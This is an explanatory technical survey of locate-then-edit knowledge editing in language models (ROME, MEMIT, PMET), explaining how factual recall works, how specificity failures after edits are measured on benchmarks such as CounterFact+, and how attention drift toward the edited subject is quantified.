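# Attention drift as a cause of specificity failures after fact edits in language models

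## How a model recalls a fact and how an MLP edit changes it

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Locate-then-edit methods do this by finding the layers that hold a fact and rewriting the weights there. For example, an editor can take a model that completes "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" and, within seconds, make it answer "New York". The edited model usually still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, but it also tends to give that answer to unrelated questions that mention the tower. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, call this specificity failure and trace much of it to attention drift, a change in how heavily the model's attention heads weight the edited subject. Judging that claim requires knowing how a transformer, the type of neural network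 behind these models, retrieves a fact and which of its parameters an edit changes.

### The residual stream, attention and the MLP

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model in which Wang and colleagues edit the tower, has 28 layers. GPT-2 XL, a smaller model that appears often in this literature, has 48. Each layer contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both act by addition. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

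$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token, here "in", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Information at "Tower" therefore has no effect on the answer until something carries it over to "in".

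Attention does the carrying. It is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head then compares the query of the receiving token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ at or before it, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

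$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and $W_O$ determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable.

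The attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so any extra weight on "Tower" reduces the total weight on the other tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Tower" doesn't depend on the words that follow, such as "is located in" or "opened in the year".

The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function $f$, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this as a lookup:

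$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V .$$

Each row of $K$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and each row of $V$ is the corresponding value. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responds. To test this idea, Geva et al. (2021) sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training snippets that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, such as snippets about television shows or snippets that end in a time range. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this interpretation and starts from the same equation.

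A single row is seldom the whole story, though. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory in it. (The keys of an MLP are also unrelated to the keys of an attention head. The literature uses one word for both; below, "attention key" always means the latter.)

### Three steps of recall

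A network built from these parts could retrieve "Paris" in many ways. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated which way GPT-2 XL and GPT-J use. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, disabled parts of the computation and recorded how its predictions changed.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early MLPs add information about the subject. To measure this, the researchers projected the vector at that token onto the vocabulary, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appear among the distinctive words of Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list in GPT-2 XL includes "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark"; for the Eiffel Tower, one would expect it to include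 "Paris". Zeroing the MLP outputs over ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile the relation, "is located in", reaches the final token. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which sets the score between two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, making the attention weight zero. Blocking the final token from attending to the non-subject tokens over a window of layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject reduced that probability by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at higher layers, in the middle and upper part of the network. The relation therefore reaches the final token before the subject does, which held for prompts with different word orders.

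In the last step, attention heads in those upper layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues projected each attention output at the final token onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. At the moment of extraction, the correct answer ranked, on average, around 1,000th in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent at "Tower". The relation already present at the final token probably lets them select "Paris".

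This account is approximate. Projecting an intermediate vector onto the vocabulary is a rough way to read it, especially in early layers, and the researchers found no extraction by attention in nearly a third of the prompts. A knockout can also miss information that moved between tokens in an earlier layer, so they blocked several layers at once. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose parameters map the subject to the attribute, so attention parameters, as well as MLPs, appear to store some factual knowledge.

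Model families may recall facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention. The edits described next were designed on GPT-type models, where the MLP is a sensible target.

### Patching, and how it locates a fact

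Patching replaces part of a computation, whereas knockout removes it. The experimenter copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and observes the effect on the output. The value can be a whole token vector, the output of one MLP or attention layer, or a set of attention weights.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of patching, to decide where to edit. Causal tracing takes three runs in the tower example.

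1. In the clean run, the model processes "Eiffel Tower is located in" and the experimenter stores every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", the vectors that enter the first layer, and the probability of "Paris" drops.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one stored vector back in its original place and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

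If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the restored vector carried information the answer depends on. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, corruption lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the final token, attention mattered more. These results agree well with the recall steps above, although the two studies used different interventions.

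A patching result depends on which two runs are compared. When the noise was much weaker, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to trace anything. Tracing picks out layers that matter for recall, but Geva and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and others that editors can also change a fact by rewriting weights outside those layers. Wang and colleagues instead use patching to compare the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, which isolates the effect of the edit from the effect of the input.

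### How ROME writes the new fact

After locating the fact, Meng and colleagues built an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes only the second matrix $W$ of one MLP, at layer 18 in their GPT-2 XL experiments and layer 5 in Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-J. ROME treats $W$ as an associative memory in a looser sense than the row-by-row reading above. The entire activation vector that enters $W$ is one key $k$, and the output $Wk$ is its value, with vectors written as columns. The aim is to find the key that stands for "Eiffel Tower" and attach a new value to it.

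**The key.** The activations at "Tower" vary with the text in front of it. ROME therefore generates short random prefixes $x_j$, runs the model on each prefix followed by the subject $s$, and averages the activations at the subject's last token:

$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

The paper's main text gives 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens, but its appendix on settings gives 20 prefixes of five or ten tokens. Averaging over prefixes helps somewhat, as the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without them. This step does not use the relation, so the key identifies the tower but contains nothing about its location.

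**The target vector.** Next ROME needs an MLP output that makes the model answer "New York". It leaves all weights frozen, substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP's output at "Tower", and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

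$P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, and $P$ is its prediction without it. $o^*$ is the new object, "New York", and $p$ is the editing prompt, "Eiffel Tower is located in". The first term falls as "New York" becomes more probable after each prefix. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It compares predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", with and without the substitution, and is meant to keep the model describing the Eiffel Tower as a tower. Meng and colleagues call the damage this term should prevent "essence drift", and they still saw some of it. After an edit that assigned the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

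The target vector $v^*$ is the vector that minimizes this loss. The loss has one term for the edited fact and one for the prompt "Eiffel Tower is a", but none for the tower's color, its height, or attention weights. Gradient descent can therefore settle on any vector that produces "New York" at the final token, including one that does so partly by increasing attention to "Tower".

**The weight update.** The last step changes $W$ into a matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v^*$ for the key $k^*$ while disturbing the stored associations as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ now hold the keys and values already in memory, the problem is to minimize $\|\hat W K - V\|$ subject to $\hat W k^* = v^*$. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as preservation of old associations plus memorization of a new one, with memorization as an exact constraint. The solution has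 a closed form:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}.$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ describes which directions existing keys tend to occupy. The keys a model acquired in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to scale, from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. The formula comes from a Lagrangian. The old weights satisfy $WC = VK^{\top}$ and the new ones satisfy $\hat WC = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k^{*\top}$. Subtracting gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, and the constraint then determines $\Lambda$. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column times a row.

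It helps to work out what the update does to an arbitrary key $k$:

$$\hat W k - W k = (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The edit always moves the layer's output in the same direction, from the old value toward the target vector, and only the size of the move depends on $k$. For $k = k^*$ the fraction is 1 and the layer returns $v^*$ exactly. For the Louvre the fraction should be small, provided the Louvre's key overlaps little with the Eiffel Tower's. But for "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the key at "Tower" should be close to $k^*$, because ROME averaged over prefixes to get a key that holds across contexts. The layer will then write something close to the New York vector into the residual stream, even though the prompt is not about location. The later layers determine whether the model answers "New York".

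Two successors to ROME compute and place the update differently. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which stores thousands of facts at once by replacing ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit and spreading the change over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) optimizes an attention output and an MLP output together so that the model predicts the new object, but uses only the MLP output to update the weights.

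### What the edit leaves unchanged

None of the three editors changes any attention parameters, so the matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay the same. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact should not disturb. They infer this indirectly, from how hidden vectors in GPT-J change from layer to layer. The heads with subject-to-attribute mappings in their parameters are some evidence against this view. If one of those heads maps the Eiffel Tower to Paris, an MLP edit leaves the mapping in place and has to overcome it.

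Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention, fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of one late attention layer in GPT-2 XL to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model repeated the new fact when given the editing prompt, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it described the tower as a symbol of France. When edited with ROME instead, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome. In this example, the MLP edit changed what the model associates with the tower, which the attention edit mostly failed to do.

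Attention weights can still change after an MLP edit, because heads compute them from the residual stream for each prompt. An edit at layer 5 of GPT-J cannot affect attention in layers 1 to 5, whose inputs are unchanged. From layer 6 upward, every head receives a different vector at "Tower" and multiplies it by the same matrices as before. This produces a different value and a different attention key, which changes the key's score against the query at the final token. Once a head passes altered information to the final token, the queries there change too. Any shift in the edited model's attention on a given prompt must therefore originate in the vectors that the edited MLP writes.

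## What specificity failure is and how it is measured

An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location changes the MLP's output at "Tower" in nearly every prompt that contains the name. Prompts that test for side effects should therefore mention the tower. The standard specificity test for edited models has no such prompts, which is one reason ROME looked precise at first.

### The neighborhood test

Meng and colleagues published the CounterFact dataset together with ROME. It contains 21,919 records, each with one false statement for an editing method to write into a model. They chose false answers that start with low scores compared with the true ones, because earlier benchmarks often tested changes that already had a high probability under the model.

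For each record, Meng and colleagues also wrote ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower, these subjects are other things in Paris, and a typical prompt is "The Louvre Museum is located in". The Neighborhood Score is the percentage of such prompts for which the edited model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "New York".

CounterFact's specificity test improved on the one in zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark. zsRE draws its specificity questions from such a wide range of facts that all the editors Meng and colleagues tried scored between 23 and 25, about the same as the unedited model. On CounterFact, the editors' scores differed widely. The unedited GPT-J scored 83.0 and ROME 78.9, while fine-tuning a single layer brought the score down to 10.3 because the model had begun to give the new answer for neighboring subjects as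 well.

The rank-one update should barely affect neighborhood prompts, since the Louvre's key overlaps little with the Eiffel Tower's. A high Neighborhood Score shows that the edit has little effect on other subjects' tokens, but a model that answered "New York" to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower could still get a perfect score. Researchers still rely on the test. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which re-examines a more recent locate-then-edit method, measures specificity on CounterFact by substituting a related subject for the edited one.

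### CounterFact+

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found the gap by inspecting individual edits. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The mention also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". The researchers called these side effects "loud facts".

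The CounterFact+ benchmark measures specificity failures by placing the edited statement in front of every neighborhood prompt. For example, one CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The neighborhood prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is" then becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct answer is still French.

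With the added sentence, the Neighborhood Score on GPT-J fell from 79 to 33 for ROME and from 82 to 40 for MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's score fell from 76 to 14. The unedited GPT-J's score also fell, from 83 to 63, so ROME's 33 should be compared with 63. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tentatively attribute the unedited model's drop to recency bias, a tendency to repeat what has just appeared in the prompt.

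Their second measure avoids this problem. Neighborhood KL divergence compares the edited model's whole next-token distribution with the unedited model's on the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)},$$

where $P$ is the unedited model's distribution, $P^*$ the edited model's, and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. Both models read the added sentence, so the recency bias of the unedited model cannot by itself produce a difference. On GPT-J, adding the sentence multiplied ROME's divergence by about five and MEMIT's by about eleven.

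CounterFact+ also reversed the ranking of the methods. FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer under a limit on how far each weight may move, scored best on all three models, with 54 on GPT-J. This doesn't make it the better editor, because its edits are weak, and weak edits also affect unrelated prompts less. Meng and colleagues found that FT-L's edits carried over to only 48% of reworded prompts on GPT-J, against 99% for ROME.

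### Prompts about the edited subject

CounterFact+ mentions the edited subject as a distraction and asks about something else. Wang and colleagues use this design, which they call the Distract Neighborhood task, and add the Relation task, which asks directly about another attribute of the edited subject. They define specificity failure as the damage that appears when edited content is in the context. Their five main scores all measure how often the model gives one answer a higher probability than another.

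| Score | Eiffel Tower prompt | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Eiffel Tower is located in" | P(New York) > P(Paris) |
| Paraphrase | "Eiffel Tower stands in" | P(New York) > P(Paris) |
| Neighborhood | "The Louvre Museum is located in" | P(Paris) > P(New York) |
| Relation | "The color of Eiffel Tower is" | P(true color) > P(New York) |
| Distract Neighborhood | "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in" | P(Paris) > P(New York) |

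In symbols, let $s$ be the edited subject, $r$ the edited relation, $s'$ another subject and $r'$ an unrelated relation. Each specificity score is the percentage of cases in which

$$P(o_{\text{true}} \mid c) > P(o_{\text{new}} \mid c),$$

where $o_{\text{new}}$ is the new object, $o_{\text{true}}$ the correct answer to the question in the prompt, and $c$ the prompt. For the Neighborhood task $c = (s', r)$, for the Relation task $c = (s, r')$, and for the Distract Neighborhood task $c = (s, r, o_{\text{new}}) \oplus (s', r)$, with $\oplus$ for joining two sentences.

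The test set has 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact and half from WikiData-counterfact, a collection of facts about entities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. WikiData-counterfact also includes prompts about other attributes of each subject, which are required for the Relation task.

Some of those attributes should change with the edit. If an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a citizen of Canada, a model might reasonably change his birthplace to Canada too, and Wang and colleagues do not want to count this as an error. His gender should stay the same. They therefore had GPT-4 label the facts in each edit and its test prompt as related or unrelated, so that the specificity tests would include only unrelated facts. They also filtered the neighborhood subjects, treating two people in the same field as unrelated unless they had worked together or interacted directly. The filter depends on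 GPT-4's judgment, and borderline cases like Bosch's birthplace have no clear answer.

### How edited models score

Wang and colleagues edit one fact at a time, test the model, and start again from the original weights. The main results for GPT-J and Llama3-8B, in percent, are these:

| Model | Editor | Neighborhood | Relation | Distract Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
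| GPT-J | ROME | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | PMET | 81.5 | 27.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama3-8B | none | 87.2 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama3-8B | ROME | 82.2 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 82.5 | 17.4 | 30.6 |
| Llama3-8B | PMET | 81.1 | 19.8 | 32.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals are at most 2.4 points either way. (Elsewhere the paper gives 79.5 for ROME's Neighborhood Score on GPT-J, and two other tables repeat Llama3's MEMIT scores under GPT-J, apparently by mistake.)

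After a ROME edit, GPT-J assigns the new object a higher probability than the correct answer on nearly nine in ten Relation prompts. ROME's results on GPT-J are still excellent by the original CounterFact criteria: its Efficacy and Paraphrase scores are both above 99, and its Neighborhood Score is only two points below the unedited model's.

An editor's overall score depends on which tests it includes. Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean of Efficacy, Paraphrase and Neighborhood, which gives ROME 91.5 on GPT-J, compared with 23.6 for the unedited model. When Wang and colleagues add the Relation and Distract Neighborhood scores to the mean, ROME gets 33.6, slightly less than the unedited model's 34.4. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores heavily, but the individual scores also show the problem clearly.

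The edit causes only part of the drop in Distract Neighborhood scores. Putting the false sentence before the question already lowers the unedited GPT-J's score from 82.4 to 62.0, and the edit lowers it further to 30.4. On Llama3-8B under ROME, the sentence alone lowers the unedited model's score by 23 points, and the edit lowers it by only another 12. Shared wording may also contribute. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits disturb unrelated prompts more when those prompts resemble the edit in wording, and a Distract Neighborhood prompt often repeats the edit's phrasing almost exactly.

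Wang and colleagues also tested TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama2-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Across all five models, ROME lowers the Relation Score by 60 to 69 points. Its effect on the Distract Neighborhood Score varies far more, from 7 points on Llama2-13B to 50 on GPT-NeoX-20B. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had found preliminary signs that specificity failures are less severe in larger models, though their unedited models also improved with size. GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest of the five, doesn't fit that pattern.

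Tests on more data show similar drops, with one exception. On the full CounterFact dataset, ROME lowers GPT-J's Distract Neighborhood Score from 62.7 to 29.4. On 2,532 records from zsRE and a set of recent Wikipedia facts, ROME lowers the Relation Score from 68.2 to 18.8, but the Distract Neighborhood Score only from 35.4 to 31.8. The unedited model already failed about two-thirds of those distracting prompts.

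The failure also occurs in methods other than locate-then-edit. WISE keeps its edits in a separate memory, and MEND trains a second network to compute weight updates. For both, Wang and colleagues measured Relation Scores of about 25 and Distract Neighborhood Scores below 6. MEND's Neighborhood Score was only 11.8, so its edits affected other subjects even in prompts that didn't mention the edited one.

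The Relation results are hard to reconcile with an earlier study, *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested 804 CounterFact edits on GPT-J with questions about other attributes of the edited subject, such as which country the basketball player Grant Hill represents. ROME scored 78.9 and MEMIT 86.8, and Yao and colleagues concluded that editors leave other attributes largely unchanged. On distracting prompts ROME scored 50.4. The two studies used different prompts and scoring methods. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write full questions and checked whether the model's answers were consistent with those it gave before the edit, whereas Wang and colleagues compare the true object with the new one. It is unclear which difference matters most. The size of the Relation failure probably depends considerably on the prompts, so a figure like 11.9 should not be read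 as the share of all questions about the Eiffel Tower that an edited model would get right.

### What comparing two probabilities leaves out

A Relation Score of 11.9 means that the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one on 88% of prompts. The score doesn't measure how often the model would write the new object, such as "New York". Under ROME, GPT-J gives the new object an average probability of 48.4% on Relation prompts and the true object 3.3%, so sampling would produce the new object about half the time. On Distract Neighborhood prompts, the averages are 24.9% and 10.5%, so sampling would produce the new object about a quarter of the time, even though it is more probable than the true object on 70% of prompts.

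A successful comparison also proves little. The unedited GPT-J has a Relation Score of 79.7 but gives the true object an average probability of only 8.8%. Most of the remaining probability goes to words the test ignores. These words could be harmless, such as a synonym or an article before the answer, or they could be wrong.

The comparison can miss errors that appear in generated text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, ROME changes the country where the television show Akademi Fantasia was created from Malaysia to France. The test prompt states this false claim and continues with "Maria Mariana II, formulated in". The edited GPT-J continued with "the French Academy", then described Maria Mariana as a French citizen born in Paris. The unedited GPT-J, given the same prompt, wrote about "a group of French writers" in 1874. Neither text begins with the name of a country. The false claim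 in the prompt influenced both models, the edited one more heavily, but comparing two country names would record only a small part of this influence.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that edits can change a model's output on many ordinary neighborhood prompts while barely lowering the two-way score. When they used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts at once into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the most likely next token stayed the same on just 76.8% of the prompts. They then varied the strength of the MEMIT term that protects existing knowledge by a factor of 10,000. From the strongest setting to the weakest, the two-way score fell by 2.6 points, while the share of prompts that kept the same most likely token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Some of those changes may be trivial, since a model can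 open a correct answer with a different word.

A specificity set can also include questions the model couldn't answer correctly before the edit. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to compare the unedited Llama model's free answers with the reference answers in zsRE's specificity set, and only about a third agreed. If an edit changes the model's answer to one of the other questions, that is a side effect, but hardly the loss of a known fact.

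Finally, a total can conceal changes in opposite directions. *EngramEdit* (2026) makes this explicit for accuracy on 11,379 unrelated zsRE prompts after 2,000 edits:

$$\Delta\,\text{Specificity} = P(W \to C) - P(C \to W),$$

where $C$ stands for a correct prediction and $W$ for a wrong one, before and after editing. Four of the seven methods in that comparison ended with higher specificity than the unedited model, because they turned more wrong answers into right ones than the reverse. The same arithmetic gives a useful lower bound for the Relation task. GPT-J's score falls by 67.8 points under ROME, so on at least 67.8% of the prompts the comparison must have flipped from the true object to the new one.

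### Consequences, general damage and the return of the old fact

Some other answers about the subject should change after an edit, and those changes are not failures. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York should also place it in the United States. Yao and colleagues test such consequences separately and call this portability. For example, after changing Watts Humphrey's university to the University of Michigan, they ask which city he lived in as a student. ROME succeeded on about 51% of these one-step inferences in GPT-J. An edit can therefore miss some of these consequences and still alter answers that should have stayed the same.

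*UniEdit* (2025), a more recent benchmark, writes the second requirement as a formula. For the edited subject $s$ and any relation $r'$ other than the edited one, the edited model $f'$ should respond as the original model $f$ did: $f'(s, r') = f(s, r')$. Taken literally, the formula would also forbid a change to Carl Bosch's birthplace. A definition of specificity therefore needs some judgment about which facts depend on each other, and Wang and colleagues turned to GPT-4 for that judgment.

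Specificity failure also differs from a general loss of ability. Yao and colleagues made 100 edits to GPT-J in sequence and then tested it on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. Accuracy was 52.1% after ROME's edits, close to guessing, and 74.6% after MEMIT's. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy after single ROME edits was 74.7%, the same as for the unedited GPT-J. One edit is therefore enough to ruin most Relation answers without measurably affecting this kind of reasoning. However, ROME raised GPT-J's average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 44 to 68, which suggests some wider damage, either spread across all edits or concentrated in a few bad ones.

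The opposite error is reversion, where the edited model returns to the old fact and answers "Paris" when asked for the tower's location. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) illustrates both errors with an update that changes the year of the Declaration of Independence from 1776 to 1777. The update has failed if the model still answers 1776, and it has spread too far if the year of the Constitution also changes. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) also separates these problems, citing Wang and colleagues on damage to unrelated knowledge and other work on edited models that revert to the original fact under adversarial prompts. Efficacy and Paraphrase scores detect reversion only on the wordings they include, so a model with near-perfect scores may still revert on others.

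Those two scores can also miss edits that apply too broadly within the edited relation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) pairs edits with negated questions. A model that had learned the tower's new location should not complete "Eiffel Tower is not located in" with "New York". The paper concludes from these tests that current editors' apparent success comes mostly from shortcuts. Neither the Relation task nor the Distract Neighborhood task includes negated prompts, so an edited model could pass both and still give the new object whenever the tower and the word "located" occur together.

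## What attention drift is and how it is measured

The edited vector at "Tower" can reach the final token only through attention. To explain the failures on Relation and Distract Neighborhood prompts, Wang and colleagues therefore measure attention drift, the difference in the final token's attention distribution before and after the edit.

### Comparing two runs on one prompt

Take one prompt and run it through the unedited model and then the edited one. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $A_{\ell,h}(j)$ be the attention weight that the final token gives to token $j$ before the edit, and $\hat A_{\ell,h}(j)$ the weight after it. The drift on token $j$ is

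$$d_{\ell,h}(j) = \hat A_{\ell,h}(j) - A_{\ell,h}(j).$$

A head's attention weights sum to 1 in both runs, so its drifts sum to zero. If "Tower" gains 0.3, the other tokens together lose 0.3.

As with Neighborhood KL divergence, both runs must use the same prompt, so that the difference comes from the edit, not the wording.

Drift isn't always harmful. When the prompt is "Eiffel Tower is located in", a rise in attention to "Tower" may help the model give the intended answer, but when the prompt is "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the same rise brings in irrelevant information about a location. The narrower term "over-attention" implies that the rise is excessive.

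### Three measures

A model has hundreds of heads, so the drifts have to be combined into one number per prompt. The broadest of Wang and colleagues' measures is a KL divergence between the old and new weights, summed over heads and layers:

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{j} A_{\ell,h}(j)\,\log\frac{A_{\ell,h}(j)}{\hat A_{\ell,h}(j)}.$$

The sum covers the layers where attention outputs strongly affect the answer. It counts both increases and decreases in attention to every token, so it would rise if a head stopped attending to the tower or shifted its attention between two words unrelated to the tower.

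The other two measures look only at $s$, the subject's last token. One takes the largest rise in any head of a layer and adds these up over layers. The other adds up the rises of all the heads:

$$\sum_{\ell}\max_{h}\, d_{\ell,h}(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} d_{\ell,h}(s).$$

(The paper prints both differences as before minus after. Its text describes excessive attention to the subject, so it evidently means a rise.)

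The largest rise in any one head and the sum of the changes across heads can rank the same two layers differently. Suppose a layer has four heads, and one head's weight on "Tower" rises by 0.60 while the other three each fall by 0.10. The largest rise is 0.60 and the sum is 0.30. If all four weights in another layer rise by 0.15, the largest rise is 0.15 and the sum is 0.60. Wang and colleagues use both measures to ask whether a few heads with large drift matter more than many heads with small drift. All three measures correlate with the probability of the new object on their specificity tests.

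The comparison measure is the size of the change on all tokens except the subject's last one, again taking the largest value in each layer. It isn't an independent control, because any attention that "Tower" gains has to come from those other tokens, so a large rise on that token always produces a large change elsewhere.

Averaging attention over the whole model would hide drift concentrated in a few heads. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), which introduces the editing method CoRE, averages the final token's attention to each word over all layers and heads. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, so if a single head raised its weight on "Tower" by 0.63, the average would rise by about 0.0014. The paper uses the average to find the word in a preceding text that receives the most attention, not to measure drift. After a CoRE edit, the most distracting words rank first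 for attention less often, and words related to the new fact rank first more often. The paper describes both changes as helpful, so here too a shift in attention can be part of a good edit.

None of these measures accounts for what a head writes into the residual stream, so a head with no influence on the answer counts as much as one that determines it.

### The key route and the value route

Suppose the edit has added a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at "Tower" by the time some later head reads it. The head multiplies this vector by its key matrix $W_K$ and its value matrix $W_V$. With vectors written as columns, and leaving out the normalization that comes before each attention layer, the edit has two effects on the head:

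$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \frac{q^{\top} W_K\,\delta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \Delta\,\text{content} = W_O W_V\,\delta .$$

Attention drift is the change in how much attention "Tower" gets because the edit changes its key, and therefore its score against the final token's query $q$. The edit also changes the value of "Tower", and therefore what the head carries to the final token per unit of attention, but this second change doesn't count as drift.

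Either change can occur without the other. The score does not change if $\delta$ is orthogonal to the direction $W_K^{\top}q$, but the head can still carry "New York". If $W_O W_V\delta$ is zero, the head attends to "Tower" more strongly and carries the same content as before.

The score also depends on the query, which differs from prompt to prompt. An ideal edit might raise the score only for queries from prompts about location. An edit that raises it for nearly any query will also increase attention to "Tower" in prompts about color. ROME's loss only weakly favors the selective edit, because its KL term penalizes changes to predictions for "Eiffel Tower is a" but not for prompts about color or other attributes.

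Inside a single head the two routes are separate, but across layers they mix, because edited content that has reached the final token changes the queries of later layers. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. In K-composition earlier layers alter the keys, and in V-composition they alter what a head moves. Drift in an upper layer may therefore have started as a change in content in a lower one.

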